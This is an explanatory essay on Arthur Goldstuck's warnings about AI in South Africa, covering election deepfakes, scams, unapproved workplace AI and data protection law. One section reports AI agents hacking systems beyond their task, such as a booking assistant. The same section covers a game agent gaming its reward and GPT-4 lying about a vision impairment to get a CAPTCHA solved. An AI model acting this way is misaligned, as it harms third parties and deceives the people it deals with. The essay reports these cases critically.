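# Arthur Goldstuck on the risks of AI in South Africa: deepfakes, misinformation, jobs and privacy

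## Who Arthur Goldstuck is and how Goldstuck sees AI risk

Arthur Goldstuck is a South African technology journalist, author and analyst who heads World Wide Worx, a technology research firm in Johannesburg. Since ChatGPT came out in late 2022, he has spoken and written a great deal about generative AI, which produces text, images, sound, video or code on request. He is an enthusiast on the whole, but on radio, in newspapers and at business conferences he also warns about forged video, scams, careless use of AI at work and lost jobs.

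Goldstuck's reputation rests partly on survey work. He led early research into how many South Africans used the internet and how much they bought online, and World Wide Worx has since studied technology in small businesses, government and financial services. The firm also surveys companies about AI for the South African Generative AI Roadmap (the Roadmap), published in 2024 and 2025 and produced for Dell Technologies and Intel, which both sell hardware for AI. He is also technology columnist for the Sunday Times and editor-in-chief of Gadget, an online consumer technology magazine, according to *Arthur Goldstuck*, a profile by the speakers' agency Famous Faces.

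The author's note in Polity's *The Hitchhiker's Guide to AI* (2025) credits Goldstuck with 21 books. Several of them collect South African urban legends, starting with *The Rabbit in the Thorn Tree* in 1990. Urban legends are close to misinformation because they spread through people who believe them. Misinformation is false content, whatever the intent behind it, while disinformation is false content spread to deceive. A forged clip of a politician can start as disinformation and then spread mostly as misinformation, through people who believe it is real.

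Goldstuck's *The Hitchhiker's Guide to AI* appeared at the end of 2023. Sandra Laurence, reviewing it that December for the technology news site TechCentral, highlighted its main caution for ordinary users, which is to "always double-check any fact generated by a bot". Goldstuck's reason is that chatbots run on language models, which he distinguishes from "fact models". They predict a plausible next sentence but do not test whether it is true.

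A revised edition followed in 2025 with the subtitle *The African Edge*. Paula Luckhoff (2025) reports Goldstuck's argument for it in *Africa's AI moment*: innovators in Silicon Valley start from a chance to make money, while innovators across Africa start from a problem that needs solving. The synopsis in Pan Macmillan's *The Hitchhiker's Guide to AI* contrasts the book with "obsessing over distant futures or Silicon Valley breakthroughs". The publisher's contrast suits an author who mostly talks about AI that people already have on their phones.

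### The highway comparison

In late 2023 an interviewer asked Goldstuck whether AI would be our downfall or our saviour. "AI is a highway," he replied, in SA Jewish Report's *New book helps us hitchhike the AI highway* (2023). The answer is only a few sentences long, and it contains an argument that runs roughly like this:

1. A highway gets people where they are going more easily, quickly and cheaply the better they plan, build and maintain it. The same holds for AI.
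2. A highway can be someone's downfall if they ignore the safety rules, or fall victim to an accident or a crime.
3. The highway did not cause that harm, "although it made it possible".
4. Nobody would shut down all highways because of dangerous drivers or criminals.

In Goldstuck's view, AI makes it easier for people to save or doom themselves, but will do neither on its own. Goldstuck mostly leaves the practical advice unstated, but this view implies planning the technology well, having rules, punishing people who break them, and continuing to allow its use.

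The point about closing highways is the easiest to accept, but it adds the least to Goldstuck's argument because hardly anyone proposes the equivalent for AI. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute asked laboratories in an open letter to "pause giant AI experiments", the best-known call for restraint that year. This was like asking builders to stop making bigger roads while traffic continues on the existing ones, so a reader could agree with everything Goldstuck says about highways and still sign the letter.

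The distinction between causing a harm and making it possible matters more. It seems right as a claim about blame, since the fraudster who clones a voice is responsible for the fraud. But a tool that makes fraud cheaper will probably lead to more of it, whoever is to blame. Goldstuck appears to accept this, writing in a passage of the book reproduced by TechCentral that technology makes "many of the bad things worse, and many of the good things better". So the comparison doesn't settle how strict the rules should be. That depends on how much worse the bad things get, how fast, and for whom, and answering those questions for South Africa requires evidence.

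### The dangers on the list, and one that fits badly

When SA Jewish Report asked Goldstuck in the same interview to name the dangers, he said that media articles already deal "breathlessly" with them and that he did not want to repeat clichés. His list included impersonation, cybersecurity, plagiarism and the reinforcement of institutional bias. Nelson Mandela University's *Change the world* (2024) describes a business breakfast in January 2024 where he took much the same tone, calling deepfakes and scams the darker side of AI and saying there was no need to panic.

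A deepfake is video, image or sound made or altered with AI so that a real person seems to say or do something they did not. Deepfakes are the modern form of the impersonation on Goldstuck's list, and he returned to them in a 2024 column about elections. Shadow AI is employees' use of AI tools that their employer has not approved. Safeguards are the rules and technical controls a company puts on AI use, such as a usage policy, checks on output or blocks on data leaks. The law relevant to both is the Protection of Personal Information Act (POPIA), South Africa's data protection law, which the Information Regulator enforces.

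Impersonation, hacking and plagiarism fit the highway comparison because each involves a person using a useful tool for a bad purpose, but bias fits it less well. Goldstuck's main example of bias is Amazon, which he discussed at the book's launch in Johannesburg on 7 December 2023. By his account, quoted by Simnikiwe Mzekandaba (2023) in *Tech expert Arthur Goldstuck’s new book deep-dives into AI*, Amazon used an AI tool to assess CVs and pass some on for hiring. Someone noticed that the tool was selecting overwhelmingly men. It had learned from the CVs of people Amazon had hired in roughly its first ten years, who were mostly men, and it marked down anyone it identified as a woman. Amazon scrapped the software and eventually closed the division behind it.

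Reuters, which broke the story in 2018, gave slightly different details. It reported that Amazon had trained the tool on CVs that applicants had sent in over ten years, and that Amazon said its recruiters had never used it to evaluate candidates. The mechanism is the same in both accounts. Goldstuck also cited a case from American banking, where AI systems scored mortgage applicants by how closely they resembled past successful borrowers, who tended to be affluent and white.

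Neither story involves a dangerous driver or a criminal. Amazon's tool could mark women down without anyone at the company wanting to hire fewer of them. A recruiter who trusted its ranking would have been using the tool as intended, and the defect was in the tool itself. Goldstuck's first premise allows for this, because a highway can be badly planned and built, but such a defect is hard to reconcile with the claim that the highway is not the cause. He drew a lesson for users from the two cases, calling them a warning against "blindly using AI". But a job applicant rejected by the software isn't using it, and so has no chance to use it more carefully.

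### A forecast about openness

At the launch Goldstuck also predicted that as governments learned to deal with AI, they would start to require openness about the models in use, how companies train them and what data goes into them. "I don't think we'll see too much objection from the AI industry," he said. According to Mzekandaba's report, he reasoned that companies knew they had to earn the trust of consumers and governments. He pointed to Google, which had announced its Gemini model that week and promised transparency about its training.

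He was soon proved right about regulation. European Union negotiators announced a deal on the AI Act two days after the launch. Since August 2025, the Act has required companies that bring a new general-purpose model to the European market to publish a summary of the content they trained it on. This is the type of legal duty he described, although a summary contains much less than the data itself, and an outsider looking for another Amazon-style bias might learn little from it.

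Goldstuck's prediction about industry looks weaker. Google and OpenAI signed the EU's voluntary code of practice, which was drawn up to help companies meet the Act's duties on such models. Meta refused in July 2025, saying the code created legal uncertainty and made demands that went beyond the Act. Some large companies did go along, as Goldstuck expected, but he underrated how openly a company as large as Meta would object.

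### Harm that no user asked for

Outside South Africa, much of the argument about AI risk concerns loss of control, the risk that an AI system acts against the wishes of its makers and users and that nobody can correct it. Goldstuck's highway comparison hardly touches this risk. The International AI Safety Report, an assessment by an international panel of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, groups the risks of general-purpose AI into misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks, and counts loss of control among the malfunctions. Goldstuck's warnings fall into all three groups, so they cover more of the field than the highway comparison suggests. The deepfakes and scams he warns about are misuse, the biased hiring tool is a malfunction, and job losses are systemic because they can spread through an economy while every individual system works as intended.

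In Goldstuck's reported remarks on autonomy, by contrast, people are in charge of the software, or ought to be. AI "is just code", he said in the January 2024 talk, and "it takes humans to make that code sing and dance". In March 2025 he warned of "a tremendous danger in relying on AI", which Fraser (2025) describes as the danger that employees stop thinking and let the software cover for them. That June he discussed AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, and called the technology "a bridge to new possibilities", according to Technology Reseller News' *The African Edge* (2025). His keynote in Kenya in November 2026 used examples from rugby and other sports. Olivia Jones (2026), in *SA authors share AI vision in Kenya*, written for Goldstuck's own magazine, Gadget, took from it the principle that the experience and judgement of the people who act on AI's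 insights remain essential.

By the time of the Kenya speech there was a good counterexample. In August 2026 an Australian man's AI assistant carried out what Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) describes as the country's first known autonomous AI hack. The man had asked it to book a fitness class that had sold out. It is hard to find the bad driver here, because his request was harmless and the software resorted to hacking while trying to fulfil it. A closer comparison would be a car that left the highway by itself and drove through a garden because the exit was closed. After a few such incidents, people would start to question the safety of the cars.

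It was not the only such case. PBS reported that hundreds of OpenAI's agents had violated restrictions and hacked into another company without being told to, and that Anthropic and Meta had had similar incidents. The Australian case is still more instructive for Goldstuck's audience, because it began with an errand anyone might give an assistant.

An essay from the Washington think tank Brookings, *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025), helps explain how software that is "just code" can do this. It starts from a position very close to Goldstuck's, that AI models are tools and do nothing unless humans tell them to, but it points out that people can describe a task badly. Developers once trained an agent to collect points in a racing game, assuming that points meant winning, and the agent learned to go round in circles picking up points without finishing the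 race. In another test, researchers told GPT-4 to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that keeps bots off websites, by hiring a human to solve it. GPT-4 got the help by pretending to be a person with a vision impairment, a lie the researchers had not asked for.

Even if Goldstuck is right that humans have to start the code, the highway comparison can fail, because the harm may come from a way of reaching the goal that no human chose. The comparison holds only if "careless people" includes the people who build the system.

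The best reply on his behalf also starts there. Fortune (2026) argued that talk of AI "going rogue" is convenient for the companies that make it, because if the public thinks of agents as autonomous, it loses sight of the human responsibility for building them. The neuroscientist Anil Seth told the magazine that such language makes the problem of control even harder. On this view, the fitness-class hack involved a product that somebody designed and released, and a good highway authority would pursue the manufacturer. The legal scholar Simon Chesterman (2026), in *They can book trips and manage work projects*, likewise holds that the law can deal with many of the mistakes agents make, but he finds the harder questions where delegation turns into loss of control. The reply seems to reach its limit there, because liability works when there is a company to sue and a system that someone can still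 switch off or repair.

Goldstuck's main focus on scams and company policy can also be defended because it at least gives the audience advice they can follow. South African voters can check a video before they forward it, and a company in Durban can decide what its staff may paste into a chatbot, but neither can retrain an American laboratory's model. Brookings similarly recommended that policymakers address present harms first and the threat from highly capable systems later. But its case for waiting relied on its judgement in July 2025 that such systems were a remote prospect, and the agents of 2026 have made that judgement much harder to maintain.

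The defence mostly holds for voters, since people who forge a candidate's voice are misusing a tool, as Goldstuck describes. It is weaker for companies. An agent with access to a firm's email and customer records can cause harm even when every employee is careful and honest, and an employee who installs one without approval exposes the firm to that risk without its knowledge. A manager who had learned about AI from the highway comparison would monitor the staff but have little reason to monitor the agent.

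## Deepfakes and false information: elections and scams

A forger can use the same software to make a foreign president appear to endorse a party or a newsreader appear to recommend an investment. Goldstuck warns about deepfakes in elections and about scams. The two harms reach people in different ways and leave different evidence.

Anyone trying to sway an election has to deceive many people, usually through posts on X, TikTok or Facebook or in WhatsApp groups. To prove harm, a researcher would have to show that voters saw the forgery, believed it, and then voted differently, stayed at home or stopped trusting the count. The secret ballot hides most of this, so researchers count forgeries and ask people about trust instead. A scammer needs to deceive only one person, through a phone call, message or advert. The victim's bank statement shows the loss but not whether the scammer used AI.

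### The column of May 2024

South Africa held a general election on 29 May 2024. On 5 May, Goldstuck (2024) wrote in *AI the new enemy of free and fair elections* that the country was tightening security around important physical sites while "digital spaces are being left unprotected", at least by the state. He quoted the defence minister, Thandi Modise, who had just promised that law enforcement officers would jail anyone disrupting the elections. The summary under the headline adds that candidates, parties "and even foreign actors" were increasingly using deepfakes and other fabricated material to deceive voters.

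The complaint about the state was overstated. The Electoral Commission (IEC), the independent public body that runs South African elections, had already made an agreement with Google, Meta, TikTok and the non-profit Media Monitoring Africa, according to *Lessons learned from South Africa's 2024 elections*, a review by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab). Voters could report suspect posts to Real411, a site run by Media Monitoring Africa, which vetted the complaints and shared them with the commission's directorate for electoral offences. Meta worked with the fact-checkers Africa Check and opened an operations centre to look for threats on its apps. The Electoral Act of 1998 also forbids publishing false information with intent to influence an election. The Information Regulator had a narrower role, since POPIA mostly covers how parties use voters' personal details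 and does little to regulate whether they tell voters the truth.

Still, Goldstuck had a point about who was doing the work. A non-profit ran the complaints site, and Africa Check and the newspapers did much of the debunking. The commission had arrangements with several large platforms but not with X, which *Generative AI and its Influence on South Africa's 2024 Elections* (Van Damme, Findlay and Cornelissen, 2024) calls the central platform for political contestation in the country.

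### The Trump endorsement

On 9 March 2024 Duduzile Zuma-Sambudla posted a video on X in which Donald Trump appears to urge all South Africans to vote for uMkhonto weSizwe, the MK Party. Her father, the former president Jacob Zuma, led the party. Somebody had made the clip with AI and put it on TikTok. Through her post, a political audience saw it on X, where it drew more than 150,000 views.

Making such a clip took little skill. DFRLab found two other X users who replied with fakes, using a free tool called ParrotAI to put new words in Trump's voice over the same footage. In one, the fake Trump calls the first video a fake and asks people to vote for the Inkatha Freedom Party. In the other, he supports the Economic Freedom Fighters (EFF). In Africa Check's *Expectations versus reality* (2024), a review of the campaign's AI fakes, Kirsten Cosser describes stiff, glitchy figures with robotic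 speech and badly copied accents. Some clips still carried the watermark of the tool used to make them.

X soon labelled the video "manipulated media", and mocking replies below the post also made clear that it was fake. Zuma-Sambudla had added several laughing emojis to her post, so she probably knew the video was fake and may have meant it as a joke. But the emojis and the label are lost when someone saves the clip and forwards it to a family group, and it's hard to say how many people saw it that way.

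About 16 million people voted in May. If each of those 150,000 views had come from a different voter, and the video had won every one of them over to the MK Party, it would have moved about one per cent of the vote. The true effect was surely a tiny fraction of that. The episode supports Goldstuck's column better on how political figures use deepfakes than on how deepfakes affect elections. A prominent party figure did spread an AI forgery of a foreign politician, and she later entered parliament for the party.

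### What researchers found after the vote

Phumzile Van Damme and colleagues made the most systematic attempt to measure the effect of AI on the election. Van Damme is a former member of parliament who now advises on disinformation, and her co-authors founded a data consultancy that tracks influence operations. They couldn't directly observe whether AI had changed anyone's vote, so they used proxies: how much AI-made disinformation circulated, how much foreign manipulation they could detect, and whether trust in government and the media had shifted. They also mapped who reposted and mentioned whom on X between 29 April and 4 June. They found few cases of AI disinformation, scattered through 2024, and concluded that these did not appear to have had a significant effect.

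The other two reviews agree. Africa Check's staff had been ready to "drown in a sea of president Cyril Ramaphosa impersonations", but it reported that most of the false information they saw had nothing to do with AI. People shared real photographs of ballots as proof of fraud and made up "leaked" memos. One series of posts passed off a May Day gathering in the Caribbean as an MK Party rally. DFRLab traced one rumour back to at least 2011. It claimed that the votes of people who stay at home go automatically to the governing African National Congress (ANC), which lost its majority in the election.

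The most serious deception that Van Damme and colleagues describe also needed no AI. On 26 May, three days before the vote, MK Party members stormed one of the commission's storage facilities and began posting pictures of blank ballot boxes, suggesting that someone was stealing votes. The researchers call this the party's "Big Lie" campaign. They say early debunking weakened the campaign, as did the party's unexpectedly good result, which gave the party less reason to persist.

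The three reviews reach the same conclusion, but they overlap a good deal, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. To some extent, all three describe what Africa Check's fact-checkers came across. Van Damme and colleagues quote Africa Check to support their main finding, and DFRLab takes some of its examples from Africa Check's debunkings, including a fake Joe Biden threatening sanctions if the ANC won.

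The trust measure is weaker still. Van Damme and colleagues point out that 57% of South Africans trusted the news in 2024, down from 61% in 2022 but far above the global average of 40%. The 2024 figure comes from the Reuters Institute's annual survey, conducted in January and February, so it can't measure how a campaign that ended in late May affected trust.

Van Damme and colleagues report that 96% of South Africans use WhatsApp, which must mean 96% of those online, since they also report that only about three quarters of the population uses the internet. Moderators cannot reach messages on WhatsApp, and researchers cannot follow them with the tools they use for public posts. Africa Check sees some of these messages because people can forward suspicious ones to its tip line, which is how it received the Biden fake. If deepfakes had been widespread in private groups, the tip line would presumably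 have received more of them. But people forward what they already doubt, so the most convincing fakes are the least likely to be reported.

The studies are strong evidence against the headline's description of AI as the election's enemy, at least for 2024, when AI had little effect on the outcome. They also give little support to the remark about foreign actors. Van Damme and colleagues found little direct evidence of foreign manipulation and only circumstantial grounds for suspecting that Russia helped the MK Party. The studies are weaker evidence against the complaint about unprotected digital spaces, because an election can be poorly protected and still escape a serious attack.

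Van Damme and colleagues suggest that the attack never came because public awareness of deepfakes made them unattractive to use. Africa Check treats that as hypothetical and prefers a simpler explanation, that disinformation was already working without AI, so nobody had a reason to change methods. This seems more convincing, but it depends on deepfakes taking more effort than older methods, which could change. In early 2024, a believable fake of Ramaphosa still took some work, while putting a new caption on an old photograph took almost none.

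### The municipal elections of November 2026

By the time South Africans voted for their municipal councils on 4 November 2026, deepfakes had become much easier to make. Tom Gshlain of the Centre for Analytics and Behavioural Change, which monitors South African social media, told a media briefing that faking anyone saying anything could cost less than a mobile data bundle. *AI exacerbates election disinformation, say experts* (Mzekandaba, 2026) reports that the centre found AI-generated videos, posts and party scorecards before the vote. One of Gshlain's examples of what the technology can do was a video of the late Nelson Mandela advising people not to vote for the ANC.

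The state had also moved in the direction Goldstuck wanted. On 4 September the commission gazetted a Disinformation Code for the election. ITWeb's *IEC gazettes code to tackle election disinformation* (2026) reports that parties and candidates had to label AI-generated content before distributing it, and to retract and correct a falsehood within 36 hours of becoming aware of it. The code carried the same sanctions as the ordinary Electoral Code of Conduct, according to SAnews' *IEC enters into partnership to counter disinformation* (2026). The commission also renewed its agreement with the platforms, which now included Microsoft but again not X.

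An AI-generated image showed Ramaphosa throwing cash from a car window. Africa Check, in allAfrica's *Ignore AI-Generated Image of ANC Leader Ramaphosa 'Buying Votes'* (2026), traced it to a 26 October post by Renaldo Gouws, a former member of parliament, who also used it as the thumbnail for a YouTube video. The video contains real news footage of Ramaphosa paying an elderly woman R2,000 in cash for knitted jerseys, but not the car-window scene. Other people then shared the image without warning that it was fake.

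Africa Check noticed misshapen hands and banknotes, and confirmed its suspicion with SynthID, which detects an invisible watermark that some AI tools add to their output. A forger who used a tool without the watermark and took more care over the hands would have been harder to catch. It is again unclear whether the code applies. It binds parties, candidates and people acting for them, so a commentator who posts such an image on his own behalf, or anyone who shares it afterwards, may have no duty to label it.

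Patel (2026) reported on 20 October, in *IEC receives over 700 election misinformation complaints, enlists Google, Meta and TikTok*, that many of the complaints involved misused photographs and AI-generated content. Two days after the vote, *IEC emerages as major disinformation target as vote counting continues*, from Moxii Africa (formerly Media Monitoring Africa), also gave a total of about 700 reported items. Neither total separates out the items that involved AI.

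The day after the vote, ITWeb's *IEC tool flags misinformation spread on socials* (2026) gave a much smaller count, broken down by platform. It listed 34 complaints to Real411, presumably from a short period, which covered hate speech and harassment as well as false information. Twenty of them (58.8%) concerned X, eight concerned TikTok, and Facebook and WhatsApp had three each. The low WhatsApp figure is not very informative, for the reason already given. The X figure matters more, because it means that most of these complaints concerned a company outside the commission's partnership.

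Older methods of spreading false information were still common. People shared a TikTok video from Rustenburg, which showed election officials in a car with ballot papers and a ballot box, as proof of rigging. Africa Check explained in allAfrica's *Video of South African Electoral Commission Officials Transporting Ballots Is Not Evidence* (2026) that the officials were carrying a sealed box used for home visits during special voting. A false "breaking news" graphic in the style of the SABC, the public broadcaster, claimed that the ANC's secretary general, Fikile Mbalula, wanted the votes of people who died under apartheid to count for his party. allAfrica's *No, South African Politician Fikile Mbalula Didn't Say 'People Killed During Apartheid* (2026) corrected the claim. The electoral commission also complained that people had posted real videos of its staff without context. Bizcommunity's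 *A belief vs a real dispute* records that claims of rigging continued online after the commission declared the results.

AI seems to have become a more ordinary part of election lying by 2026, without replacing other forms of it. This reading is provisional because the 2026 election was only a month ago, and reviews of the 2024 vote took between seven weeks and six months to appear.

Better forgeries also make it easier to deny real footage. Gshlain said at the briefing that once the public knows about fakes, anyone caught on a clip can say it was AI. In the commission's own survey, 52% of respondents felt confident about recognising fake news in 2025/26, down from 62% in 2023, according to allAfrica's *SA Local Elections Will Test Voters' Ability to Spot Fake News* (2026). Some of that fall may be healthy, since people probably overrated their ability before. Goldstuck's advice to double-check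 is sound, but only 18% said they regularly verified election information before liking or sharing it.

### Scams

Goldstuck commented only briefly on impersonation and scams in 2023 and early 2024. His reasoning is easy to infer, though, and in some ways it is stronger for theft than for elections.

By early 2024 scammers had put the face of Leanne Manas, who presents breakfast television on the SABC, into fake adverts for slimming products and online trading. Such an advert can be as crude as the Trump video and still make money. If 100,000 people see it and only 20 believe it, those 20 may each lose their savings. A cloned voice on the telephone is also harder to expose than any election fake, because nobody else is listening. Rival parties, journalists and users of X all had reasons to scrutinise the Trump clip, but a woman who hears her grandson asking for money has to judge the call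 alone, perhaps within a minute.

In one well-documented scam in early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about US$25 million after a video call with deepfaked colleagues. The date, victim and amount lost are all known, whereas no election study contains comparably specific evidence of harm.

South Africa's national figures are much less informative about AI. The country's banks share information on crime through the South African Banking Risk Information Centre (SABRIC), which recorded almost 98,000 incidents of digital banking fraud in 2024, with losses of more than R1.8 billion. That was up from about 52,000 incidents and losses of just over R1 billion in 2023. SABRIC has warned that criminals use AI to write more convincing messages and to imitate voices, but it divides these losses only by channel (banking apps, online banking and mobile banking).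 If a caller talks a customer into approving a payment, the loss is therefore counted the same way whether the caller used a cloned voice or not.

The steep rise is therefore not a reliable measure of AI fraud, since criminals were talking customers out of passwords long before voice cloning, and more people now bank on their phones. The totals could also miss part of the problem, because someone who willingly sends money to a fake trading scheme may be too embarrassed to report it, or may not count as a victim of bank fraud. Goldstuck's warning about scams is plausible, but the size of the problem is unknown. Banks could estimate it better at fairly low cost by asking every defrauded customer whether the caller sounded like someone they knew.

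## Company use of AI without rules, and the protection of personal data

Goldstuck had little data on scams, but he has his own survey of companies, the Roadmap. He argues that companies adopt generative AI faster than they make rules for it, that employees then use AI tools without approval (shadow AI), and that this leads to data leaks and errors. In a 2025 article on the Roadmap's results, he compared business leaders' enthusiasm to a gold rush in which many had "misplaced the map", and warned that data leakage was "just one careless prompt away". The survey clearly shows that rules are scarce and shadow AI is common, but it contains very little evidence of harm.

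### Who answered the survey

*The South African Generative AI Roadmap 2025* (World Wide Worx, 2025) surveyed people at just over 100 organisations with more than 200 employees each. About 72% of them were IT decision makers and 17% made strategic decisions. Manufacturers made up 31% of the sample and professional services 1%, so the survey has almost no data on law and accounting firms, which hold a lot of confidential client data. It also leaves out small companies. *Scaling AI for SMEs*, by the mobile operators' industry body GSMA, describes AI use among South Africa's smaller firms and startups as still at an early stage.

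The survey probably undercounts shadow AI, because IT managers can report only the unapproved use they know about. They should know whether their company has a policy, but they may not know what the sales team pastes into ChatGPT.

Dell and Intel paid for the research, and both benefit if companies buy hardware for AI or worry about data leaks. In the foreword, Tony Bartlett, a Dell sales director, looks forward to PCs that run AI locally "without sharing data in the cloud", so the survey's warning about data is also a reason to buy a new computer. The two sponsors also placed a promoted article about the findings, *SA businesses embrace gen AI* (2025), in TechCentral. Still, the published results include several that are unlikely to help sell hardware: 39% of respondents called high costs a barrier, 51% had no plans to implement generative AI formally, and 26% saw no time saved.

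### How fast shadow AI grew

World Wide Worx asked whether a company used generative AI through an officially approved tool, unofficially, or both. With about 100 respondents a year, some of the movement between 2024 and 2025 could be chance. If both samples were random and had exactly 100 members, the 95% margin of error on a change from a share p to a share q is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/100 + q(1 − q)/100).

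For overall use, p is 0.45 and q is 0.67, which gives a margin of about 13 percentage points. The same formula gives the other margins in the table.

| Companies reporting | 2024 | 2025 | Change in points | Margin in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any use of generative AI | 45% | 67% | +22 | ±13 |
| Approved tools only | 11% | 15% | +4 | ±9 |
| Unofficial use only | 24% | 32% | +8 | ±12 |
| Both official and unofficial use | 10% | 20% | +10 | ±10 |
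| Any unofficial use (the two rows above combined) | 34% | 52% | +18 | ±13 |

On these assumptions, the rise in use is real, but the rise in purely unofficial use, which news reports highlighted, could be due to chance. Unofficial use of any kind, including at companies that also use AI officially, rose by 18 points, which is more than the margin of error. The samples are unlikely to be truly random, though, because companies interested in AI are probably more willing to answer questions about it.

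Shadow AI, the unofficial use of AI at companies, grew mainly because AI use grew. The share of AI-using companies with unofficial use barely changed, from 76% in 2024 (34 of every 45) to 78% in 2025 (52 of every 67). The share with an approved tool rose from 47% to 52%. The figures support Goldstuck's claim that approval lags far behind use, but they don't show that the lag is getting worse.

Of the 35% of companies with an approved AI tool, more than half also had unofficial use, which suggests that employees don't turn to shadow AI only because their employer offers nothing else. Some may prefer the chatbot they use at home, or the approved tool may not do what they need.

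AI use has kept rising. The 2026 edition of the research, renamed the SA AI Index, has a new partner, Altron Digital Business, which is part of a South African technology group that sells AI services. Malinga (2026), in *AI adoption surges, but returns remain elusive*, reports that World Wide Worx interviewed 100 decision makers by telephone, again at organisations with more than 200 employees, and that 93% of the organisations used AI. A Bureau for Economic Research survey in early 2026, which had no link to World Wide Worx, found that 95% of the managers who responded used AI in their working week. Its 358 respondents were registered users of an economics website, so they are not typical of South Africans, but the similar result makes it less likely that the sponsor's interests inflated the Index's figure.

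### Few rules, and a missing six per cent

Only 14% of respondents in 2025 had a company-wide strategy for generative AI. Another 22% had one in some divisions, and 9% said nobody oversaw the technology at all. On safeguards, World Wide Worx reports the answers of companies that use generative AI:

- 37% had none
- 22% had none but planned some
- 15% had basic usage policies
- 7% monitored output for false or harmful content
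- 6% had controls against leaks of sensitive data or intellectual property
- 13% had comprehensive safeguards, covering safety, privacy and bias

Goldstuck reports that 35% of companies have "either basic policies or more advanced governance" and 59% have no measures in place, which leaves 6% unaccounted for. The last four categories add up to 41%, and the difference between that and his 35% equals the size of the leak-control group, so he seems to have left that group out. The omission makes companies look slightly less careful than they said they were, but it does not change the main point, because 59% is the correct total for those with no measures.

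The answers add up to 100%, which suggests that each company gave only one, so a company with both a policy and leak controls would have had to choose between them. The 13% with comprehensive safeguards presumably block some leaks too, so the share with some protection against leaks is probably closer to 19% than to 6%, which is still low. Only about 67 companies in the sample used AI, so the margin of error on the 59% is about 12 points, and the true figure could be a little under half.

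It's hard to tell whether companies have improved since. Large organisations scored an average of 32 out of 100 for governance in the 2026 Index, according to Malinga, but the Index is new, so there is no earlier score to compare this with. Goldstuck told Malinga that "a score by itself means little" and that it would be useful for measuring later changes.

### Has it done harm?

Very few companies reported any harm. In 2025, 1% said generative AI had caused a security breach, 1% a privacy breach and 1% damage to their reputation. The sample included about 67 companies using AI, so each 1% probably represents one company, possibly the same one each time.

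In 2024 the figures were higher, at 4% for security breaches and 5% for privacy breaches. World Wide Worx suggests that the drop may reflect better oversight. But the share of companies refusing to answer doubled, from 11% to 22%. The true rate of security breaches in 2025 could therefore be anywhere from 1%, if none of those companies had suffered one, to 23%, if all of them had. The range for 2024 is 4% to 15%, which falls entirely within the 2025 range, so the survey cannot show whether security breaches became rarer.

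A company must also notice a breach before it can report one. An employee who pastes a client list into a chatbot on a personal phone leaves no trace on the employer's systems, and few of these companies had controls that would detect this even on an office computer.

Respondents blamed unauthorised use for every incident in both years, and World Wide Worx concludes that shadow AI "remains the risk vector". In 2025 that conclusion rests on perhaps one company. Most respondents were IT managers, who approve the official tools and have some reason to blame unapproved ones. Tredger (2026), in *IT leaders urge stronger governance as shadow AI creeps to the endpoint*, reports on a global survey of 687 IT and security staff. It found that 22% of their companies had experienced an AI-related cost or security incident, and that companies with deeply integrated AI had them about 40% more often than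 those still exploring it. Jamf, which ran the survey, sells software for managing Apple devices, and an unexpectedly large bill counts as a "cost incident". Even so, incidents were most common in the companies with the most AI in official use, which doesn't fit well with the idea that the danger lies in what the IT department hasn't approved.

Better evidence of errors comes from the legal sector, which the Roadmap hardly covers. In January 2025 a High Court judge in Pietermaritzburg checked nine judgments that a law firm had cited in the Mavundla case and could find only two. A chatbot had probably invented the rest. The judge referred the matter to the Legal Practice Council, the profession's regulator.

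### What the law already requires

According to iAfrica, Goldstuck said of the 2025 results that companies were working in "a regulatory and ethical vacuum" and that the harm could grow the longer this went on. Their use of personal data is regulated, however, because they have had to comply with POPIA since July 2021 and the Act has no exemption for AI. It places most duties on the "responsible party", the organisation that decides why and how to process someone's information. A contractor that processes the information on its behalf is an "operator".

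Suppose a clerk at a furniture chain has a spreadsheet with the names, identity numbers and balances of 300 customers who are behind on their payments. The clerk pastes it into a free chatbot, using a personal account, and asks for reminder letters and a list of customers who should lose their store credit. The chain is the responsible party, even though nobody there approved the chatbot.

The chain needs a lawful ground for using the data (section 11), and any further use must be compatible with the purpose for which it collected them (section 15). Debt collection probably meets both requirements, but the chain would probably breach section 15 if the chatbot's provider kept the spreadsheet to improve its models. Section 10 also limits processing to data that are relevant and not excessive, and the chain does not need an identity number to write a reminder letter.

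Section 19 requires reasonable technical and organisational measures to keep the data secure, including steps to identify foreseeable risks. With two thirds of large companies using generative AI, the chain would struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen a clerk doing this. If the chatbot's provider counts as an operator, section 21 requires a written contract that binds it to the same standard of security. The chain has no such contract, because the clerk is using a personal account. The provider's servers are also likely to be abroad, and section 72 allows the transfer only under certain conditions, such as when the customer consents or when a law or binding agreement adequately protects the data.

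Under section 22, the chain must tell the Information Regulator and the customers as soon as reasonably possible if it has reasonable grounds to believe that an unauthorised person has accessed or acquired the data. Lawyers could argue about whether the paste alone triggers this duty. The duty would be clearer if someone hacked the clerk's account and copied the spreadsheet from its chat history. In either case, the chain cannot notify anyone until it finds out what happened, and with shadow AI it may never find out.

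The clerk's second request raises a separate problem under section 71, which restricts decisions that substantially affect a person and rest solely on automated profiling, for instance of creditworthiness. If the chain cuts off credit to everyone on the chatbot's list without a person considering each case, it probably breaks this rule unless an exception applies. One exception covers decisions connected with a contract, but the chain would then normally have to let customers respond and give them enough information about the reasoning to do so, which would be difficult if the clerk has only the chatbot's answer.

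An approved business account solves several of these problems, because the provider can agree by contract to keep the data secure, not to train on it, and to protect it abroad. The lack of such a contract is a stronger reason to worry about shadow AI than the handful of incidents in the survey. However, an approved account does not prevent a careless credit decision.

The Regulator can fine a company up to R10 million under section 109, and customers can sue for damages under section 99 even if the company was not negligent. Enforcement has been slow. The Regulator issued its first fine, of R5 million, in July 2023 to the Department of Justice, which had ignored an order to repair its security after a breach in 2021. In *Rogue AI is a governance problem for South Africa's banks*, Spickett (2026) also holds banks and insurers accountable, rather than the AI model or its vendor.

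### The policy with invented sources

Goldstuck's "vacuum" better describes the lack of rules written specifically for AI. The government was working on a national policy that, according to Baker McKenzie's *South African AI policy moves towards approval* (2026), would have left AI to existing regulators in each sector instead of creating a single new one. The communications department published the draft for comment on 10 April 2026. DLA Piper's *The Withdrawal of South Africa's Draft Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) recounts that the government withdrew it on 26 April because its references included sources that did not exist, apparently invented by an AI tool.

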